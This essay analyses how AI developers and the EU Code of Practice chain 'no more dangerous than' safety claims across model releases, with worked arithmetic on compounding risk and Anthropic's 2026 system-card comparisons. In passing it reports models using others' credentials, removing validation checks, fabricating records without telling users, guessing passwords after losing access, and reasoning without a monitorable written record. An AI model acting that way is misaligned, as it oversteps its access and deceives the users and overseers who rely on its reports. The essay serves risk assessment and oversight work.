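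Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler check, but it is becoming less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A clean reasoning record is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than about an older model, because Astra can do more without writing anything down.

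Automated searches can find behaviour that no fixed suite covers. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to vary tasks, observe a model's response and adapt their next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests, which it can run on other models. Like the jailbreak prompts written to defeat earlier GPT models, these tests are biased against the model whose behaviour prompted them, so auditors comparing two models should search both equally thoroughly.

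OpenAI simulates deployment by having a new model continue real conversations, which can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends these simulations partly because they look less like tests, though inconsistent tool responses can still show that they are simulated.

Outsiders can run few of these checks because developers rarely give them access to a closed model's activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need this access to counter evaluation awareness, including awareness that goes unstated.

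## What a chained safety claim assumes

Even a test that measures the same thing in every model covers only part of what makes a model dangerous. Harm also depends on the safeguards around the model, who uses it and what it can access. A developer who argues that a new model is safe because an earlier one was therefore makes assumptions about these factors that no test score can establish.

### The argument, premise by premise

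Call the reference model A and the new model B. In full, the argument runs:

1. A's risk was acceptable.
2. B is no more capable than A in the relevant domain, such as biology or hacking.
3. B's tendencies, such as its willingness to deceive, are no worse than A's.
4. B's safeguards are as strong as A's.
5. B's access to tools and data, its users and its surroundings are no more dangerous than A's.
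6. Therefore B's risk is acceptable.

To extend the chain, the developer puts B in A's place and compares a third model, C, with B.

Anthropic (2025) published an argument of this kind in its pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible, and listed circumstances in which that conclusion might not hold for a later model. Anthropic decided that the conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

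"Acceptable" describes a decision, which can rest on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not assert that the risk was high. But because the claim covers all these models, a gap in the case for Opus 4.6 affects the others too.

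Developers can reply that absolute risk is very hard to measure for any model. *MARIA* (2025) argues that absolute thresholds are rarely workable and recommends comparing a new system with a baseline instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this to an AI system that helps people evaluate bids for contracts. The baseline is the existing, fully human process, which the organisation had already formally accepted, so the safety case does not defend it again. Relying on that earlier acceptance is reasonable for a process with a long record, but a new AI model has no such record, so somebody has to assess at least one model in absolute terms before comparisons can begin.

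The claim that B is no more capable than A is usually false for a new flagship model, because developers intend flagships to be more capable. It is more plausible for compressed copies and minor updates. Anthropic allowed for small improvements, but its conclusion about Opus 4 would come into doubt if a new model's reasoning improved by as much as leading models had improved in three months of early 2025. Lower capability reduces only the harms that require skill. Anthropic was reassured by Opus 4's unreliability on long tasks, since sabotage would take many steps without a visible mistake. But the same unreliability makes a model more likely to give wrong medical advice by accident.

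A model's tendencies can change even when its capabilities do not. Anthropic says alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so it expects to audit nearly every new fine-tuned model before relying on the earlier conclusion. A partial audit may be enough for a model built from the same base in a similar way. Anthropic exempts small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it doesn't expect to affect alignment. Compute alone would be a poor guide to whether a patch affects alignment, because fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. The exemption therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's expectation, which a short test could check.

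Safeguards can fail in places that assessors don't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to them. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

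A safeguard can also become weaker without changing, because a more capable model may learn to evade it. Anthropic expected this to happen with models not much more capable than Opus 4. It helps the developer's case that filters and access controls are easier to check than a model's tendencies, because a tester can send a forbidden request through every route to the model and see whether anything stops it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

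A model's surroundings can become more dangerous after the assessment, even if the model doesn't change. Users may connect it to new tools, or many more people may start using it. If the rate of harm per conversation stays the same and the number of conversations grows tenfold, so does the expected harm. People may also gain access they weren't meant to have. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without its blocking biological filters for about two weeks.

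A developer can answer this objection by stating in the claim the conditions in which the model may be used, then watching for changes to them. Anthropic did this for Opus 4. Its conclusion would be in doubt if, for example, another major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a new model was doing in a risky setting.

### When "no more dangerous" stops chaining

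The relation "no more dangerous than" is transitive when it holds exactly. But no test can establish that it holds exactly, and once assessors allow a margin, increases in risk can add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose model A causes 4 serious incidents per million uses, the margin is 1 and the highest acceptable rate is 5. Model B causes 5 and passes against A. Model C causes 6 and passes against B, although its rate is unacceptable.

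Margins also compound within a single link, because the argument makes four comparisons between A and B. Suppose risk is proportional to capability, to the tendency to misbehave, to the failure rate of the safeguards and to exposure. If an assessor allows each to be 10% worse for B, B's risk can be 46% higher than A's (1.1 to the power 4). After four links, the last model's risk can be 4.6 times A's.

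Verbal ratings can hide increases in risk. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so models with different levels of risk shared a label. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but changed the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

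### Equal in each domain but not in total

Two models can score exactly the same on each separate test and still pose different risks, because harm often requires two things to go wrong together. Suppose testers send A 1,000 dangerous requests. A can give useful help with 100 of the 1,000, and its filter misses 100 of the 1,000. If whether A can help with a request is unrelated to whether the filter misses it, about 10 requests will both get past the filter and receive useful help.

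Like A, B can help with 100 requests and has a filter that misses 100, so the two score the same on the capability test and the filter test. But B's filter misses exactly the requests that B can help with, perhaps because both depend on the same unusual technical vocabulary. B therefore gives useful help with 100 requests, ten times as many as A. A tester would discover this only by running the model and its filter together.

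The number of models in service also matters. A new release often runs alongside older ones for months, and each can cause harm. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the total. Five models with independent 1% chances would carry a combined chance of 4.9%, even though each is as dangerous as the others. A criminal can also get more use out of several models with different strengths than out of any one of them.

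### How one mistake spreads

If A's assessment is wrong, the same mistake affects B, C and every later model that relies on it. Suppose a full assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. Five independent assessments of the same danger would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. In a chain with one full assessment and four comparisons, the chance of missing it is still about 10%, because accurate comparisons carry the first mistake forward. A reader who sees five approvals may think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

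The comparisons can introduce mistakes too. If the first assessment has a 90% chance of being right and each of the four comparisons has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.9 × 0.98⁴, or 83%.

Comparing each model with its predecessor does not reveal a fault that both share, as Anthropic's missing filters illustrate. The filters had been missing from the feedback platforms since Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, so a later model there was no less protected than its predecessor. The claim "Its safeguards are as strong" would have been true at every link in the chain. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the feedback platforms. After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other, similar problems were more likely to exist.

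The evidence for successive models can also overlap less obviously. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to conduct or score parts of the alignment audit of Opus 4, sometimes as the only model. It also cited the two models' similarity as a reason not to expect dramatic changes in Opus 4. If Sonnet 3.7 had a hidden tendency to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, both the audit and the argument from similarity would be weaker. Anthropic checked the scoring mainly through dozens of hours of human review, which is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the earlier model.

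### Comparing a model with what is already available

Developers also compare their models with other developers' models when they assess marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between a situation with a new model and a baseline without it. The baseline may be unaided humans, the technology of a past year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers use all of these, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline.

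The choice of baseline matters most when the baseline includes recent AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can appear incrementally safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster was 1.0% before a group of models appeared, and each release raises the current level by a tenth. The first developer reports a rise to 1.1%. Each later developer treats the earlier models as already available and reports only the rise from the current level. After ten releases the chance is 2.6%, but no developer has reported adding more than 0.24 points. The tenth developer would have had to report a rise of 1.6 points against the original baseline.

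Percentages don't show the absolute size of such increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The problem is harder to reverse with openly released models, because nobody can recall their weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore describes judging each open release against the developer's previous one as a slippery slope.

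By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but this last condition sets no fixed minimum.

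Williams and colleagues doubt that reducing safeguards to match a competitor would leave total risk unchanged. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, criminals would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents depend on how many people use poorly protected models, so a second such model adds to the harm. Williams and colleagues contrast AI with European transport, where a rule known as GAMAB ("globally at least as good") forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline becomes stricter as technology improves.

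Defenders have a good reason to keep the comparison, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference the release will make. If anyone can already get the same help from a free model, withholding another may prevent little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model offers more than existing tools do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

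Marginal risk measures how much one decision changes the total risk, so it can be small even when the total is enormous. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply to the post gives a counterexample with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 points. Those contributions add up to 9.6 points, so the three marginal analyses together leave out almost 90 points of the total risk.

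Anthropic's policy covers both absolute and marginal risk. Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses, for each kind of threat, the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects and what it has done to alert the public and policymakers.

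When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The extra approvals are required only for comparisons with other AI systems whose risks Anthropic regards as unavoidable. A chain that compares each Claude model with its predecessor would not trigger them, so the requirement to report absolute risk protects better against drift within a lineage.

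Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also value the reports, but note that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. They also point out that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would draw less attention than a pause. They argue that the earlier policy would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't, because that would have released it from a commitment to pause.

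### What makes a chain trustworthy

Chains of comparison work well in metrology, the science of measurement. An inspector checks a shop's scale with weights that a laboratory has compared with more accurate weights, and so on back to a national standard. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* calls a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the measurement uncertainty.

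Suppose a reference weight is uncertain by 1 milligram and each of four successive comparisons is uncertain by 2 milligrams. If the errors are independent, the last weight is uncertain by √(1² + 4 × 2²), or about 4.1 milligrams. More careful comparisons would reduce that uncertainty, but if the reference is 10 milligrams too heavy, every later weight will still include the full 10-milligram error.

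The kilogram had this problem until 2019, because it was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. By about 1990, the cylinder and its official copies had drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms in a century, and comparing them could not show which had changed. Metrologists eventually redefined the kilogram using a constant of nature. Nobody has found a comparable constant for the danger of an AI model, so assessors have to re-examine the reference model from time to time.

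Safety engineers keep a similar record in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers update the case after deployment, both periodically and when specific events occur. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists changes that should lead to retesting instead of reliance on an earlier assessment, including changes to the training data, the architecture, the tools a model can use and the way the developer releases it.

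Anthropic's pilot report uses both fixed and moving references in its list of such events. Its limit on reasoning improvements compares every new model with Opus 4. Another condition is met by a fivefold increase in a certain kind of training, or by gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power, since the last covered model in regular use. On its own, this condition would allow four successors to each gain the equivalent of four times the computing power, or 256 times in total. The comparison with Opus 4 should stop the chain long before that.

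Together, metrology and safety cases suggest six conditions for a chained safety claim:

1. The developer fully assesses one reference model in absolute terms and keeps it fixed. This means preserving its weights, its outputs and a record of its safeguards.
2. Every release takes a common core of tests, with unchanged prompts and scoring rules.
3. The developer sets a total error budget in advance: the largest rise in risk since the reference model that the whole lineage may accumulate. The budget includes measurement error, and errors that all the tests share count in full at every link.
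4. At regular intervals, testers compare the newest model directly with the reference model and run it together with its safeguards.
5. The reference assessment has an expiry date, because users, tools and attackers change even if the model doesn't.
6. The developer records which claims depend on which assessments, and withdraws the dependent claims if it downgrades the reference model. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, similarly requires a laboratory that finds faulty work to consider its effect on earlier results and recall them where necessary. The EU's code has a withdrawal rule of its own.

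### Five releases under these conditions

Suppose a developer fully assesses Release 1 in January. The release complies with 2.0% of 10,000 harmful requests that will stay in every later suite. The developer decides that compliance may rise by at most 1.5 percentage points over the whole lineage, and that the assessment expires after a year.

| Release | Main change | Compliance | Change from previous release | Upper limit on rise since Release 1 |
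|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | Full assessment | 2.0% | – | – |
| 2 (April) | Compressed copy of Release 1 | 2.4% | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 (July) | Fine-tuned from Release 2 | 2.9% | +0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 (October) | Release 3 with web access and new tools | 2.9% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 (next January) | New model trained from scratch | 3.4% | +0.5 | 1.7 |

The last column gives one-sided 95% limits, assuming churn against Release 1 of 2% for Release 2, 3% for Releases 3 and 4, and 4% for Release 5. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor, using a margin of 0.8 points, would have accepted all five if churn between consecutive releases stayed at or below 3%. Together, the margins would have guaranteed only that Release 5 was within 3.2 points of Release 1.

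Releases 2 and 3 stay within the total budget, so they can rely on the assessment of Release 1 if short audits find no new dangerous abilities or tendencies and the safeguards still work. Release 4 has the same weights and score as Release 3, but it can now act on the web. This makes the premise about access false, so the developer has to assess the new tools before release, whatever its score.

Release 5 exceeds the budget. It also arrives as the assessment of Release 1 expires, and it inherits no weights from the earlier models, so there is little reason to expect it to behave like them outside the tests. The developer must bring its compliance down and assess it fully. If Release 5 then passes, it can become the new reference, but the limit on compliance should stay at 3.5%. Allowing another 1.5 points above each new reference would let compliance keep rising in larger steps.

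Now suppose that in March the developer discovers that its filter has never worked for one group of users, a fault that predates Release 1. The claim for Release 1 then fails, and so do the claims for Releases 2 to 4, which relied on it. The claim for Release 5 still holds only if its own assessment tested the filter for that group. Withdrawing the claims doesn't prove that any of the models caused harm. The developer can repair the filter and restrict access for the affected users while it investigates, but it can't use the four earlier approvals as evidence that no harm occurred.

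## How developers and the EU compare new models with old ones

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains rules for applying a safety conclusion about one model to another. The chapter is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the voluntary Code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

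Before putting a new model on the EU market, a signatory normally has to fully assess the model's systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The signatory also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Appendix 2 reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

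### What can serve as a reference

Developers apply Appendix 2 to one risk at a time. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An old model can be a safe reference for cyberattacks without being one for manipulation. For each risk, it has to meet three conditions:

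1. It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
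3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before the Code can therefore qualify as a reference without the Code's full assessment. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market at the time, and all three could qualify this way. Similarly, when US medical device regulation began in 1976, manufacturers could cite older devices whose safety the FDA had never individually assessed. Under the Code, later evidence can disqualify an old model. The route also becomes less useful as capabilities rise, because a new model must not outscore its reference, but small or compressed models can still use it.

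### What the new model has to show

Appendix 2 sets three tests for the new model. First, after identifying the model's risks, the developer must not foresee any way for the harm to happen that is materially different from those identified for the reference model. Second, the model's scores on light-weight benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error". Third, the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and have no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

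Taken literally, the word "all" makes the test of scores very strict. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, each as likely to favour one as the other, the new model has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of not scoring higher on any of them. Some tolerance is unavoidable. The Code also lets developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk, but it gives no figure for the tolerance or for what counts as a minor gain.

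"Within a negligible margin of error" could mean that the developer detected no increase, or that it showed any increase to be negligible. Appendix 2 supports the second, stricter interpretation because it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information, which should make it harder for an imprecise result to pass. Suppose the reference model scores 40% and the new one 42% on 400 biology questions, with 12% churn. The 2-point increase is not statistically significant, but the true increase could be as large as 4.8 points. If an increase above 3 points would matter, the developer hasn't shown that the models are similar enough.

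The test of known differences depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for them. A benchmark of biological knowledge doesn't measure a model's willingness to deceive, and a developer who never examined that tendency would know of no change in it. Such a developer should need a larger safety margin, because the margin has to cover uncertainty from missing information. Appendix 2 also doesn't expressly excuse developers from running their own evaluations.

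Each comparison is between one version of each model. Releases such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a version with filters could qualify as similarly safe even if the version without them did not.

### What the developer gains

A model that passes brings its developer four exemptions:

- The developer doesn't have to arrange an independent external evaluation of the risk.
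- After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It can skip the six-monthly updates of the Model Report that the Code requires for a developer's most capable models. The new model must qualify for every identified risk.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

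The developer still has to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the choice of reference model and the claim of similarity. The developer must also explain why no outside evaluator took part, keep monitoring the model, and report serious incidents.

These exemptions also make Appendix 2 hard to study, because a developer who relied on it could lawfully keep the summary private. No developer is publicly known to have done so, but that is weak evidence that nobody uses the exemptions. The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on the appendix. Companies have had a template since August 2025, when METR (2025) published an example safety framework for signatories with a section on similarly safe models. METR notes that the example doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

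The Code also compares models in its rules against model theft. A developer doesn't have to follow these rules for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better open model. The Code doesn't specify whether the exempt model must be inferior in every respect, so it isn't clear whether the rules apply to one that is weaker overall but better at hacking.

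### Can an exempted model become a reference?

The Code doesn't directly address whether model B, after gaining exemptions by comparison with model A, can serve as the reference for model C. Whether Appendix 2 allows chains of exempted models is therefore a matter of interpretation.

The Code's wording suggests that B can't serve as a reference. A reference that went on the market after the Code's publication must have "completed the full" risk assessment. Under Appendix 2, if B loses its own reference, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the same assessment. If B still has parts to complete, it hasn't completed the full assessment. Readers are also meant to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

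A developer could answer that the Code requires outside evaluators "unless" a model is similarly safe, so B's developer did everything the full assessment required for B. Appendix 2 does not expressly bar an exempted model from becoming a reference, and the drafters could easily have added such a rule.

The dispute may be narrow, because only one of the four exemptions, the one from independent external evaluation, clearly concerns the full assessment. The others concern access after release, updates and publication. If B's developer commissioned an external evaluation anyway and cut nothing else, B would seem to qualify on either interpretation.

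If exempted models can't be references, every exempted model is compared directly with one that either had a full assessment or predates the Code, so small increases can't build up over several exempted releases. The developer can still change the reference, but the new one must either predate the Code or have risks the developer has judged acceptable in absolute terms. If exempted models can be references, each release may add another "negligible" error and another "minor" gain, and the k × m bound applies.

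A reference model can also lose its status, for instance when new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. B's developer then has six months to find another safe reference model or to treat B as subject to the whole Code, which includes completing any parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between the end of June and September 2026.

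Other duties continue during the six months. A developer must update the Model Report within a reasonable time if new evidence materially undermines its safety justification, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. But if exempted models can be references, delays could accumulate, because C's developer might wait until B lost its own status and then claim another six months.

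### Anthropic's comparisons in 2026

Anthropic explains its published comparisons mainly through its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, rather than through Appendix 2. In two system cards from summer 2026, it compared each new model with different references depending on the risk.

| Risk | Sonnet 5 (30 June) | Opus 5 (24 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Comparable to Opus 4.8 | Less capable than Mythos 5 |
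| Automating AI research | Well below Mythos 5 | Comparable to Mythos 5 |
| Harm from misaligned actions | No significant increase since Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | No increase since Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |
| Safeguards against hacking | Similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Those of Fable 5, with one relaxation |

The comparison of Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 on AI research is the easiest to defend. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It applied both conclusions to Sonnet 5 without running a new staff survey. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test in this area, often by a wide margin. In one task, Sonnet 5 made language model training 26 times faster on average, compared with 70 times for Mythos 5. "Less capable than" is a transitive relation, and measurement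 error is unlikely to reverse the order when gaps are this large.

For novel weapons, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials of how much the model helps people. Because it judged the results comparable to those of Opus 4.8, it repeated its conclusion about that model: the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it is uncertain how much it might speed up the work of those who already have the expertise.

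Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a virology test (0.45 versus 0.47), but generally did better at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Under Appendix 2, Anthropic would have had to explain why that better result didn't matter. It could also have used Mythos 5 as the reference, since Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both tests.

Sonnet 5 was less capable than recent Opus models, which lowers the risk from misalignment, but it was also less well aligned, which raises it. It still improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 did not significantly increase the overall risk, which it rated "very low" but higher than before Mythos Preview. It also cited near-zero rates of undetected misbehaviour in two tests, and monitoring of internal use that found no long-term strategic deception. Few people had used the model internally,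 which limited what the monitoring could reveal.

A model's limited ability is a reasonable defence against the catastrophes that Anthropic was rating, but not against everyday harm. Under the Code, weaker alignment than the reference model would count as a known difference in tendencies, and the developer would have to show why it didn't materially raise the risk.

Anthropic also described Sonnet 5's handling of harmful requests as "broadly comparable" to that of Sonnet 4.6. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), the share of harmless replies fell from 97.71% to 96.65%, a drop several times larger than the stated uncertainty of about 0.15 points on each figure. The share of replies that failed the test therefore rose by nearly half, from 2.29% to 3.35%. With the system prompt for Anthropic's chat service, the share that failed fell by more than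 half, from 1.71% to 0.80%. Users of that service would therefore see an improvement, even though a company that builds on the bare model would see a decline.

### When the tests no longer separate two models

Opus 5 was a harder case because it performed much like the strongest Claude models. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable. If the published intervals are independent, the true gap could range from about 5 points in Mythos 5's favour to 7 in Opus 5's.

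For AI research, Anthropic had direct evidence about Opus 5 and didn't need the index to reach a conclusion. Its staff had used the model extensively in their own work and found that it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. Internal measures also showed no jump in the pace of research when the model arrived. This evidence would remain valid even if the assessment of Mythos 5 turned out to be wrong.

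There was less evidence on novel weapons. As with Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests because it judged that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5. But Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many of those tests, including the virology test, where it scored 0.59 compared with 0.56. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 based on a small set of additional experiments.

In these experiments, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Each had to bind to a protein that regulates muscle growth but avoid binding to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice at different settings. In one run, it dropped the requirement to avoid the similar protein and then produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced none. The model got stuck checking its own work in both runs.

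Three runs can't establish much by themselves. If both models were equally likely to succeed, a single success among the three runs would still come from Mythos 5 a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run the experiments at scale, though it saw the same excessive checking in other work. Users might be able to correct this habit with better instructions or software, in which case the experiments understate what Opus 5 can do. Trials with human participants could have tested this, but Anthropic left them out because it considered Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5.

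Even the safeguards against hacking differed slightly from the reference model's. Opus 5 found working exploits less often than Mythos 5 in one test (99 against 132), and Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it may look for vulnerabilities in source code. This change helps programmers secure their software, but under the Code a developer would have to consider whether it also helps attackers.

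### When a reference model's rating changes

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" when it released Opus 5, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and its tendencies were no more worrying. Anthropic also had evidence about Opus 5 itself, which did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on an automated behavioural audit. In internal use, fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies involved attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service. In one such case, an intermediate version that had lost access to a service tried to log in by guessing common passwords.

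On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the rating in the summary of Fable 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment. Anyone who had copied the earlier rating would have compared later models with the wrong baseline.

The assessments of both models relied on the assessment of Mythos Preview, during which Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for Mythos Preview, but warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. A more capable successor can therefore rely on the assessment only if the processes have improved. Anthropic reports that it monitored Opus 5's training in a similar way to Mythos Preview's, but this alone doesn't show whether it had fixed the errors.

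Anthropic's August Risk Report, published three weeks after the release of Opus 5, raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk to "low". The September system card for Fable 5.1 gives the same rating. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models Anthropic had released, so the company could not argue that its assessment of a more capable predecessor already covered that risk.

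Anthropic does not appear to have published a new rating for Opus 5. The Risk Report covered the period up to 15 July, before that model's release. But the "very low" rating in Opus 5's system card described the risk from Anthropic's models as a group. Once Anthropic had raised its estimate of the group's risk, the argument that Opus 5 added nothing to that risk supported a rating of "low". This is an inference from Anthropic's reasoning, and the company has not announced such a rating. Opus 5 may well be safer than the models it was compared with, as its audit results suggest, but establishing that would require a separate assessment.

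Under the Code, the same change would not necessarily start the six-month period. A reference model loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and a developer may consider a "low" risk acceptable. A reference model could therefore turn out to be more dangerous than its developer had thought and still be a valid reference.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the Risk Report also kept its estimate for automated AI research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because the latest models had saturated Anthropic's best tests. Sonnet 5's conclusion on AI research came from Mythos 5, so some of that doubt applies to it too. But Sonnet 5's much lower scores leave more room for error than Opus 5's do.

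### What triggers a new analysis

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 2 April, also required a published risk analysis when Anthropic released a model "significantly more capable" than any covered in the most recent Risk Report. By the end of June, according to the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic was comparing new models with "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks".

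The April wording kept the reference fixed until the next Risk Report, which was due every three to six months, while the later wording allows it to change between reports. Suppose "significantly" means at least 5 points on a capability scale, and the latest Risk Report covers models scoring up to 100. Anthropic releases a model that scores 106, analyses its risks in a system card, and then releases another that scores 110. The April wording requires an analysis of the second model because it scores 10 points above the best model in the Risk Report, but the later wording does not because the second model scores only 4 points above the first.

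This reference can only move up, and only when Anthropic publishes an analysis. If Anthropic doesn't publish one for the model at 110, it has to compare a later model at 112 with the one at 106, and the 6-point gap triggers a new analysis. The rule therefore prevents small, unexamined gains from adding up indefinitely.

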